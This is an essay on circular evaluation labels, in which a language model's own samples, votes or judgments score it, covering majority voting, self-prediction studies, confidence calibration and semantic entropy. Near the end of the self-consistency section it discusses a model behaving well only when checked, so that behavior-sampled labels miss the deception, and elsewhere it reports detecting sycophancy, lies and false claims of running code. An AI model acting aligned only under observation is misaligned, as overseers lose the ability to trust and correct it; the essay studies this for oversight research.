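# Circular labels: testing and training a language model against its own outputs

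## Where evaluation labels come from and how they become circular

A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To test such a model or train it further, developers need a way to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. They usually compare each output with a label, the value that counts as correct, such as an entry in an answer key, an expert's rating, or a note that one reply is better than another. Developers used to get most of their labels from people, but now they often get them from a language model, sometimes the one they are testing. These labels are cheap, available for any question, and often right. But they tend to be wrong on the same questions as the model, and on those questions the test shows no error.

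### Samples, scores and gold labels

*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) explains text generation for engineers. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far and adds it to that text. Because each token has a probability, each possible answer to a question has one too, and together these form the model's probability distribution over answers. A sample is one answer drawn at random from that distribution, so two samples for the same question can differ unless the developer turns the randomness off.

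The simplest score is 1 if a sample matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The average over many samples is the accuracy. In training, the same score can be used as a reward, and the training procedure then makes rewarded answers more probable. An incorrect label therefore makes the measured accuracy wrong in a test, and if it is used in training, it changes the model by rewarding wrong answers.

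A gold label comes from a source that does not depend on the model under test, such as an answer key or a careful human rating. Gold labels are scarce. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers frequently regard human annotation as the "ground truth", but that collecting it takes too much time and money to scale up easily. Stronger models make the shortage worse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every new task needs its own answer, test or criterion, and these are expensive in expert fields. Checking also takes more work as the models' written reasoning grows longer. Once a task approaches the limit of expert ability, human evaluators may need a model's help to find the mistakes. Creative writing and open-ended questions may also have several good answers, with no single one that can serve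 as the label.

Gold labels also limit the performance a test can measure. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes this limit for search engines, which researchers test by labeling documents as relevant or irrelevant to a query. A system loses points for finding a relevant document that the annotator missed, so the test cannot distinguish a system that is better than the labels from one that makes mistakes. Human and machine labels both have this limit, but if a model wrote the labels, the limit is that model's own performance, and the system under test may be the same model.

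### Three families of labels taken from the model

Without an answer key, developers can ask the model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives the usual intuition for why this helps. There are many ways to get a question wrong and typically very few to get it right, so a right answer should recur more often than any particular wrong one. Users of a model take such a vote to get better answers. The winning answer becomes a majority-vote label when someone treats it as correct, which developers do to fill in missing answer keys and to reward models in training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) groups agreement with a related signal, the model's certainty, measured from the probabilities it assigns to its own output. Rewarding agreement assumes that consistent answers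 tend to be correct, and rewarding certainty assumes the same of confident answers. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they aren't guaranteed to hold.

A model judge is a language model that scores an output, or compares two and picks the better one. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), developers use judges to evaluate models, to improve them during training and to annotate data. Li and colleagues distinguish judges that are given a reference answer from judges that aren't. If a human wrote the reference, the judge mostly checks whether the output matches it, but a judge with no reference has to rely on its own knowledge and does badly in fields it knows little about. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) notes that it is increasingly common for the same model to write a text and score it. This can happen unintentionally, when the writer and the scorer share an underlying model or a similar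 prompt.

The remaining family is preferences that the model writes for training. In the standard method for training chatbots, people rank answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the chatbot trains to score well on the predictions. A developer can let a model do the ranking instead. "Self-Rewarding Language Models" describes a method in which one model writes several responses, judges them, and then trains on pairs made from its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude constructs training data for future Claude models, including "rankings of possible responses". Claude does this using a constitution, the company's document on how the model should behave. The document comes from outside the model's own outputs, but Claude still interprets it itself.

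### Ten samples and three scores

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the answer key lists B. A developer samples ten answers from the model, and seven are A and three are B. The model's accuracy against the key is 0.3.

If the developer has no answer key, they can use the majority vote as the label. Here the label is A, which seven of the ten samples match, so the score is 0.7. The developer could instead show each sample to the same model and ask whether the answer is correct. The ten samples do not determine the model's verdicts, since judging is a separate task with its own distribution of outputs. If the model approves all seven As and two of the Bs, the score is 0.9, even though A and B cannot both be right. A judge can easily approve incompatible answers when it sees them one at a time.

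| Source of the label | What counts as correct | Score of the ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | B | 0.3 |
| Majority vote | A | 0.7 |
| The model as its own judge | All seven As and two of the Bs | 0.9 |

The formulas show where the problem lies. Write $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the sampled answers. The majority-vote label and the score against it are

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_i = a], \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_i = \hat{y}].$$

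Neither the majority-vote score nor the judge's score depends on the true answer. If the answer key had A instead of B, the model's accuracy would go from 0.3 to 0.7, but the majority-vote score would stay at 0.7 and the judge's score at 0.9. The majority-vote score measures how concentrated the model's answers are, and the judge's score measures how readily the model approves them. Yang and colleagues say the vote provides "no independent guarantee of correctness".

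Drawing more samples makes the majority label more likely to be wrong when the model gives a wrong answer most of the probability. If that answer has a 70% probability, it gets an outright majority about 85% of the time with ten samples and more than 99.9% of the time with a hundred. The extra samples remove the random variation that was the only possible source of a correct label.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 responses per question from each of three open models on 150 competition mathematics questions. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, but at least one of the 16 responses was right in 87.7%. So 43% of the wrong votes (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%) resembled the example above, with the right answer present but outvoted. In the rest, none of the 16 responses was right. Ma and Zhang also drew eight more responses from the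 same model and let them overturn the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. They rarely overturned it when five or six had to agree, and never when seven or eight did. When the original vote was wrong, the new responses mostly failed to agree on any answer.

### What makes a label circular

A label is circular when someone computes it from the outputs of the model it is used to score, or of a closely related model, and treats it as evidence of something beyond those outputs. The majority answer A is a good label for what the model usually answers, but it becomes circular when the developer reports the model's agreement with A as an accuracy of 0.7 in a results table.

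This problem arose in medicine long before it arose in language models. Radiologists call it incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a test looks more accurate than it is when it forms part of the standard used to decide who is ill. This often happens when the standard is a clinician's diagnosis, because the clinician has usually seen the test result. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that reads dental X-rays, shows that whether a standard is adequate depends on what the developer claims. An expert's marking of an X-ray is an adequate standard if the developer claims that the software finds dark areas on that X-ray, but not if the developer claims that it detects the disease, since the expert and the software have looked at the same picture.

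Search evaluation can be circular in the same way. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, imagines defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude that it is the perfect search engine. The circularity is harder to see when a language model is the judge, because judgments seem different from search results. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) argues that labeling documents as relevant is fundamentally the same task as ranking them. The model's labels may be very good, but they are still the output of another system.

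An external anchor breaks the circle. It is any source of evidence whose errors do not come from the model under test, so it can contradict the model. Examples include answer keys, human ratings, a program's behavior when it runs, and a proof checker's verdict. An anchor does not have to be perfect. In the dental review, a three-dimensional scan is independent of the ordinary X-ray but catches only about 90% of the disease that tissue samples reveal. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that software tests, though they may be badly written, are stronger evidence than a model's confidence or agreement because they do not come from the model's own distribution.

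### Random noise, leaked questions and synthetic data

It is tempting to file circular labels under ordinary label error, since every answer key has some mistakes in it. But random mistakes are fairly benign. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that the key is wrong with probability $e$, regardless of what the model answers. A model with true accuracy $a$ then gets a measured accuracy of

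$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

With $e = 0.1$, a model that is right 30% of the time scores 34%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 58%. The gap shrinks, but the better model stays ahead, as it does for any $e$ below one half.

Circular labels can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose the answer key for 100 questions consists of model X's majority answers, 80 of which are correct. Model Y gets the same 80 right and 10 more. Graded against this key, X's majority answers score 100, while Y scores between 80 and 90, because it loses a point on each of the 10 questions where it corrects X and can match the key on the other 10 only by sharing X's mistakes. In medical testing, a simulation in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect standard distorted the measured difference in accuracy between two tests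 fairly little, unless its errors were strongly correlated with those of one test and not the other.

When a model writes a benchmark's reference answers, its errors favor any model that shares more of them than its competitors do. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), which uses reference answers written by OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, makes an argument that benchmark builders sometimes give, that errors in the answers "affect all models equally" and so leave the rankings intact. That would be true if the errors were random. The paper also makes a better argument, that the model that wrote the answers, the seven that took the test and the three that judged it share no training pipeline. The strength of this argument depends on whether models from different companies make different mistakes.

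Leaked test questions are another problem that people confuse with circularity. If a test's questions and answers were in the training data, the model may score well from memory. The labels are still correct and independent, but the model's score is misleading. New questions fix this problem but not circular labels, because the model will make the same mistake when labeling a new question as when answering it.

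Training on text that a model wrote is not circular in itself, either. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, collected 540,000 mathematics problems from an online forum and had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, write up to 32 solutions to each. They kept only the solutions that reached the expected answer. For 190,000 of the problems, the expected answer came from the forum discussion, so the label came from outside the models. The other 350,000 had no such answer, so the team used the most common answer among the models' solutions instead. In the ten-sample example, this procedure would keep the seven wrong solutions as training material and discard the three right ones. The team also removed problems that closely resembled those in popular benchmarks, which guards against leakage but does not correct a wrong majority.

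A model from the project still won an international competition, solving 34 of 50 problems that had never appeared online. The answers to those problems came from outside the model, so the result is evidence that the training helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of the forum answers from that of the majority-vote labels. Circular labels on most of a dataset evidently need not ruin a model, but in the ten-sample case they turn an accuracy of 0.3 into a reported 0.7. This raises the questions of when circular labels hide failures and what breaks the circularity.

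## When the model's own behavior is the right answer

When the question is what the model usually answers, rather than what is true, the majority answer A from the ten-sample example is the right label, and no outside source could supply a better one.

If the correct answer to a question would change with the facts while the model stayed the same, the question is about the world, and the model's samples are only a proxy for the answer. If the correct answer would change with the model while the facts stayed the same, the question is about the model, and the label should record the model's sampled behavior. For example, whether a model refuses a request is a question about the model, but whether it should refuse is not. Some questions, such as how likely the model is to be right, depend on both, and these cause most of the confusion.

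Drawing more samples helps answer questions about the model's own behavior, although it only entrenches a wrong majority vote. If the model answers A 70% of the time, five samples estimate that frequency with a standard error of about 0.20, and a hundred samples reduce the error to about 0.05.

### Tests of self-prediction

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed a test that several later papers build on. They give a model a prompt and record its answer, with the randomness turned off. In a separate conversation, they ask the model to suppose it had received this prompt and to name a property of the answer it would have given, such as its second character or whether it is an odd or even number. They ask for a property because, if asked for the whole answer, the model could ignore the hypothetical and respond to the prompt. The model must also reply without written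 reasoning, because otherwise it could write out the answer and read the property off it.

At first, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as someone who always guesses the most common response to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and GPT-4o's average accuracy on datasets outside the training set rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. GPT-4o still did no better than that guess would on some properties, such as the third word of its answer, and models struggled with tasks that involve long outputs, such as writing a story.

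*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without training them first. Its benchmark, IntrospectBench, has 796 items in four tasks. In one task, the model predicts a particular word of its response, from the first to the tenth. Scores ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. In another, the model reads an ethical dilemma and predicts, without reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning. The label is the average of ten runs in which it does reason. A model whose first choice usually stays the same after reasoning could score well by reporting that choice, so Naphade and colleagues also recorded the model's immediate choice without asking for a prediction. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were.

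In the other two tasks, the model must identify which of five phrasings of a question led to a given response, and recover a secret word from clues it wrote itself. The experimenters chose the question and the word, so these labels come from them, not from the model's behavior. The clue task also separates the models poorly, because all of them score above 90%.

A model's behavior is usually a distribution, so a single sample can be a poor label. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) addresses this by sampling repeatedly. It adds an "observer" to the open model Qwen3.6-27B, a separate role that shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about the assistant. For each training prompt in the behavior-prediction set, the researchers drew five responses from the assistant and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write questions and answers about the five responses as a group.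 In a later stage, the observer states the probability that the assistant will show some behavior after a particular edit to the prompt. Its reward depends on the squared gap between that probability and how often the behavior appears in the assistant's samples.

The researchers then tried the observer on tests it had not trained on, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), lies under pressure and false claims to have run code. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of the behavior gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly and 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read the transcript. This is good evidence that training on labels from sampled behavior can help with oversight, though it comes from a single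 model, and the test for cheating on coding tasks has only 40 items.

### Why a correct prediction needs a control

A high score shows that a model predicts its behavior well, but not that it has special access to itself. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" will be right 80% of the time. Any competent reader may also be able to work out the answer from the prompt. To claim that a model has information about itself that outsiders lack, one has to compare its predictions with those of an outsider that has seen the same evidence.

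In Binder and colleagues' test, the outsider is a second model trained on the same examples of the first model's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* makes a similar comparison, and two larger models trained on the observer's data reached only 0.684 and 0.647. Naphade and colleagues also found that models predict themselves better than other models predict them (p = 0.021), but their outsiders had not trained on the target's behavior, so they may have done worse because they had seen less evidence rather than because they lacked the target's access to itself.

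The outsider can be simpler than a language model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment whose labels came from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. The original researchers had sorted sentences about everyday moral conduct into two groups according to the activations each sentence produced. After being shown some labeled sentences, the model sorted new ones with above-chance accuracy, which looked like introspection. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the input embeddings, the vectors the network looks up for each token before any further processing. The probe did at least as well as the model. A related experiment asked models to predict whether their stored knowledge or a conflicting claim in the prompt was stronger inside them. A probe given only the embeddings of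 two names, such as France and Rome, scored 57%, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B.

Singh and colleagues also shuffled the labels that defined the groups in the sentence experiment, so that the groups no longer related to meaning. The labels were still facts about the activations, and a model with access to its activations could in principle have learned them. Accuracy dropped almost to that of always guessing the larger group. The labels in both versions were true of the model, so they weren't circular, but people drew the wrong conclusion from the score.

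In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) also warn that a model may predict itself best without any introspection, because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. They therefore included pairs of models that differ only in their random starting values. They asked 21 open models questions such as which of two sentences is better English, and compared each model's answers with the probabilities that it and every other model assign to those sentences. The answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But once the analysis accounted for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model.

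This objection applies to Binder and colleagues' comparison, since Llama and GPT-4o are not very similar. However, Song and colleagues' models had no training in self-prediction, and training may create an ability that ordinary models lack. Binder and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on comparison with a second model. They trained a model to behave differently in some situations, without giving it any facts about its new behavior, and its predictions about itself changed to match.

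Singh and colleagues accept that such results can show privileged access. They add that the model may run its usual computation for the prompt and derive the property from the result, which isn't self-monitoring in any strong sense. A developer who only wants forecasts of behavior doesn't need to care about this, because they can check forecasts against new samples. How the model produces its reports matters more for reports that nobody can check.

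Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, look for the source of introspection inside the network. They trained Qwen3 models to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with random hidden weights on five attributes such as noise and price, and then asked the models to state the weights. They graded these reports against the weights that best explain the model's choices, because grading against the hidden weights would penalize a model for accurately reporting a preference it had learned slightly wrong.

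Early in training, the choices of one 32-billion-parameter model already correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to report anything. The parts of the network that mattered for choosing and for reporting also overlapped more in models with accurate reports (a similarity of 0.34) than in models with inaccurate ones (0.08). So accurate reports seem to share a cause with the behavior, at least in this narrow setting.

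### Three targets for confidence

A statement such as "I am 70% sure" mixes a question about the model with a question about the world. Developers train models to make such statements by setting a numerical target for each question, and they have three candidates. Write $y$ for a random sample from the model on question $q$, and $y^*$ for the entry in the answer key:

$$f_a(q) = \Pr(y = a \mid q), \qquad s(q) = \Pr(y = y^* \mid q), \qquad g(q) = \max_a \Pr(y = a \mid q).$$

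The answer frequency $f_a$ is how often the model gives a particular answer $a$. The success rate $s$ is how often its samples are correct, and computing it requires an answer key. The agreement $g$ is how often the samples give the most common answer. Developers without a key use agreement in place of the success rate, sometimes after grouping the samples by meaning, as in semantic entropy.

| Target | Value in the ten-sample example | Question it answers correctly | Needs a key? |
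|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency of A | 0.7 | How often does the model answer A? | No |
| Success rate | 0.3 | How often is the model right? | Yes |
| Agreement | 0.7 | How concentrated are its answers? | No |

The frequency of answer A and the agreement are the same number, 0.7, used for different purposes. The model's success rate is 0.3, so 0.7 overestimates it by 0.4. Agreement equals the success rate only on questions where the most common answer is correct.

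A common training method minimizes the squared difference between the stated confidence $c$ and the target $t$. For a single question, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c-t)^2 \mid q\right] = \left(c - \mathbb{E}[t \mid q]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t \mid q).$$

The stated confidence affects only the first part, which is smallest when $c$ equals the average target. Correctness matters only if the developer used it to set $t$. If $t$ is 1 for each correct sample and 0 for each wrong one, the best confidence in the ten-sample example is 0.3. If $t$ is the agreement, the best confidence is 0.7, and further training only moves the model's stated confidence closer to 0.7.

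Researchers usually measure poor calibration with expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that has fully learned its target gives the same confidence values as the target, so it has the same calibration error. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* that the trained model "inherits the calibration of its target".

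Hedna and colleagues tested this with a method that adjusts a small model's stated confidence while it works through a stream of 2,000 questions. They ran it on Llama 3.2-3B with two targets. One was the agreement among ten samples. The other was self-rated truth. To compute it, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability it gave to "True", relative to the probability it gave to "True" for some alternative answers.

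| Training target | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.510 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.432 | 0.443 |
| Self-rated truth | 0.050 | 0.587 |

Training on agreement left the calibration error two and a half times as high as it was without training. AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, fell below one half, so wrong answers tended to get slightly higher stated confidence than correct ones. Hedna and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to give the same answer repeatedly whether or not it is right, which makes agreement high on many questions that the model gets wrong.

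Self-rated truth also comes from the model, so the experiment doesn't show that every internal target fails. It worked here because it happened to track correctness fairly well on this model. But on Qwen 2.5-3B, its calibration error was slightly higher than that of the confidence the model already stated (0.257 against 0.247), so there was nothing to gain from training on it.

The method may also rely more on outside labels than "label-free" suggests. Self-rated truth depends on a temperature setting, which controls how much the differences between candidate answers count. For Llama 3.2-3B, the target itself has a calibration error of 0.065 at the temperature Hedna and colleagues chose. At roughly twice that temperature, the error is 0.169, hardly better than the untrained model's. For each of their four main models, the chosen temperature has the lowest error of those they report, and computing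 that error requires an answer key.

The success rate explicitly uses the answer key, but developers can still misuse it. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B, a small model that stated near-maximum confidence on almost every question. Despite the paper's title, the training target was the success rate. Cacioli drew ten samples for each of 2,000 trivia questions, counted how many were correct according to the key, and converted the count into a confidence between 5% and 95%. After training, AUROC had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy had fallen by 7.6 percentage points.

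Cacioli blames the plan's filter, which kept only questions whose most common answer was correct so that wrong answers would stay out of the training data. The filter removed 893 questions, including all 729 that the model never answered correctly, and the remaining targets were almost all near 95%. Agreement and the success rate are equal on the questions that remained, because the filter had removed those on which the answer key would have corrected the model.

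Without the filter, AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. This second run was unplanned and needs replication. The model's stated confidence was almost always 5% or 95%, but its answers were correct 22.3% and 77.1% of the time at those two levels. It had learned to sort its answers by how likely they were to be correct, but not to give accurate probabilities. Its accuracy still fell by 7.5 points.

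In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) keep the low-confidence examples without teaching the model wrong answers. They train it on the stated confidence in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only in correct responses. They sample 50 responses per question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In the ten-sample example, A would get 0.15 and B 0.65. The targets average 0.3 across all ten samples, so the success rate remains the best single confidence for the question.

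This training reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.344 to 0.142 on mathematics benchmarks. On general reasoning benchmarks the error fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. Low calibration error doesn't guarantee a high AUROC. As Wang and colleagues note, a model that always states its overall accuracy has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. Hedna and colleagues came close to producing such a model when they used an answer key to fit a standard correction to Llama 3.2-3B's stated confidence. The calibration error fell to 0.021, and every corrected confidence was between 0.56 and 0.61, close to the model's accuracy of 0.576.

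### When the model changes to fit the prediction

Training a model to predict itself can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its behavior easier to predict. In the extreme case, a model that completes every number sequence with 2 can predict perfectly that its answer will be even. The label is still right, because the model does answer 2, but the developer wanted a better description of the old behavior, and training changed the behavior instead. Comparing the model's score with that of always guessing its most common response reveals this extreme case, since that guess is now right every time too. Finding milder changes requires comparing the model's behavior before and after training.

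In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how a cue in the prompt, such as a hint at the answer, affects its response. All the training explanations described the model's behavior before training. That behavior changed somewhat during training, so for some prompts the original explanation was no longer true. On those prompts, the trained model's explanations matched its new behavior 79% of the time in a task with hints, 82% in one with moral judgments and 63% in one about refusing requests. Grading against the original labels would have counted these correct explanations as errors.

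The explanations matched the new behavior only when the training also penalized departures from the original behavior. Without that penalty, the behavior changed more, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. Labels sampled from a model's behavior therefore go out of date, so testers have to draw new samples after each round of training. Even with new samples, an accurate explanation may describe a fault. For example, a model that always gives in to the user's hint and says so gets a perfect explanation score but is still sycophantic.

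*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* used a similar remedy, with regular training steps that pull the assistant back toward its original outputs, but the assistant still changed somewhat. Every other detection method also improved on average when used on the trained assistant, and the AUROC for asking it follow-up questions rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The assistant may have become better at reporting its behavior, or its misbehavior may have become easier to detect. The outside model that read only transcripts improved much less, from 0.828 to 0.848. This is evidence against a change in visible behavior being the main cause, but the experiments do not settle the question.

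### When a faithful report is wrong

A model can also report its certainty accurately and still be wrong more often than that certainty implies. Suppose it answers each of 100 questions many times, gives its most common answer 90% of the time, and states a confidence of 90%, but that answer is correct on only 60 of the questions. The stated confidence matches how often the model gives the answer, but is 30 percentage points too high as a probability that the answer is correct. Drawing more samples cannot reveal this gap, because the model will keep giving the same answer about 90% of the time whether or not it is correct.

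Such a report can still be useful. If the gap is stable, a developer can measure it on questions with known answers and correct for it elsewhere. This correction requires outside labels and works only if the new questions resemble the old ones.

### The case for optimizing self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for self-consistency. They use the word more broadly than for agreement among samples on one prompt. It covers any relation that ought to hold between a model's outputs on related prompts. A function $\phi$ scores a set of prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together with the model's responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and training raises the expected score

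$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, \dots, x_n, y_1, \dots, y_n)\right].$$

To reduce sycophancy, for instance, the developer writes two versions of a question that differ only in the opinion the user expresses. The model scores 0 if its two answers are equivalent and −1 if they aren't. Each answer may look fine on its own, so grading answers one at a time can miss the sycophancy.

Checking a model's answers for consistency has the advantage of not needing an answer key. If two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. But the contradiction does not show which one, and answers that agree can both be wrong. Pres and colleagues themselves cite work in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

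Pres and colleagues distinguish between two ways of making a model consistent with what it says about itself. Self-description training changes the description to fit the behavior, while self-alignment training changes the behavior to fit the description. Behavior is a legitimate target in self-description because it is what the model is describing. In self-alignment, the model's own verdict is often a proxy for something else. For example, if a model trains on its ratings of its own summaries, the ratings are a proxy for the summaries' quality. They acknowledge that such training relies on good outputs being easier to verify than to generate.

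They make a more important concession about confidence. They count calibration as self-description because the model estimates its own performance. But their formula depends on whether each sample is correct, and they note that the model cannot compute this itself and that doing so takes "some external source of ground truth". Their argument is therefore convincing where consistency is itself the goal, as in descriptions of behavior or answers that shouldn't depend on the user's opinion, but it gives no reason to treat consistent answers as accurate.

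Pres and colleagues also concede that a model can pass a consistency test with useless behavior, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They suggest either training on ordinary objectives at the same time or penalizing departures from the original model. Ordinary training can bring in outside evidence about which answers are right, whereas the penalty keeps the model close to its old behavior, including its mistakes.

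They also discuss an objection about deception. A model could become consistent around a harmful policy, such as appearing aligned whenever someone is checking. They reply that a model trained to explain itself faithfully might report its deceptive intent. But the labels for such training come from sampled behavior. If the model behaves well whenever developers sample it, the labels will describe good behavior, and a model that reports good behavior will match them.

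## Agreement among a model's own samples as a sign of truth

A model's sampled behavior is the right label for questions about the model, but developers also use it for questions about the world. They reason that if a model keeps giving the same answer, that answer is probably correct. This is often true, and two widely used methods depend on it. Majority voting uses agreement to pick an answer, and semantic entropy uses it to estimate how far to trust one.

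### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting among a model's own answers for models that reason in writing before they answer. They gave a model a few worked examples, drew 40 solutions to each question, ignored the reasoning and kept the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM 540B got 56.5% of the questions right with a single solution and 74.4% with voting.

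"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" hypothesizes that correct solutions agree more often than incorrect ones. In one of its examples, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. Subtracting both distances from 60 gives 25, as does working out that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracting 20. PaLM's samples included both methods. With the randomness turned off, PaLM left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. But wrong answers can also agree. Leaving out the last 15 miles is an easy mistake, and a model prone to it would answer 40 repeatedly.

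Voting also can't recover an answer that the model never gives. The small model UL2-20B scored 0% at joining the last letters of four words, both with one solution and with the vote.

### Semantic entropy

A vote requires answers that match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. In ordinary prose, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so counting strings makes a model look less certain than it is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this in three steps:

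1. Draw several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A smaller language model reads them in pairs, together with the question, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy of the result, a standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads.

For a question $x$, with $s$ for an answer and $c$ for a group of answers that share a meaning, the semantic entropy is

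$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x).$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two answers have the same meaning, so they form one group with probability 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.33. The entropy is zero when every answer has the same meaning.

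When a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, as some don't, a developer can instead use the share of samples in each group. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this works about as well. In the earlier example with seven As and three Bs, it gives an entropy of 0.61, whichever answer the key lists.

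Farquhar and colleagues wanted to catch confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might correctly say KRAS G12C on one run and then say KRAS G12D on the next. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because of misconceptions in its training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or training that rewarded it for misleading people. Their method doesn't help with these, so they say it "does not guarantee factuality".

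The measure of success was AUROC, here the probability that a correct answer has lower entropy than a wrong one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and datasets, so in roughly one in five random pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the model's samples agreed more on the wrong one. Entropy over exact wordings averaged 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.698.

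AUROC measures only how well the answers are ranked, so a user can't infer from it what share of the low-entropy answers are correct. Computing it also requires knowing which answers are correct.

### Why agreement cannot settle the truth

The argument against treating agreement as a sign of truth has two premises. The first is that an agreement score depends only on the model's output distribution. The ten-sample example showed this for the vote, and it also holds for semantic entropy, whose formula doesn't contain the true answer. Semantic entropy uses a second model to group the answers, but that model is used only to check whether two answers mean the same thing, not whether either is true.

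The second premise is that the truth can differ while the distribution stays the same. This is clearest when a fact changes. Suppose a model names the head of a company correctly in 99 of 100 samples, and tomorrow the company appoints someone else. The model's weights won't have changed, so its samples will have the same distribution and entropy, but its answer will be false. Similarly, a model may answer two questions about unchanging facts with 99% agreement on each and be right about only one.

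The score therefore cannot establish whether an answer is true. Drawing more samples, grouping them more carefully, or applying any other formula to the same distribution does not change this.

This argument shows only that agreement among a model's samples does not prove their answer is true. Agreement could still be evidence, just as smoke is a good reason to look for a fire even though there can be smoke without one. The argument does not establish how strong that evidence is.

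### Whether errors scatter

The best argument for treating agreement as a sign of truth is that models learn from text by many people describing the same facts, so the true answer should come up repeatedly while errors vary. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this argument to voting. Even when a model is right only 30% of the time, the right answer will win the vote if the wrong ones are diverse. For example, if seven wrong answers each have a probability of 0.1, the right one leads with 0.3.

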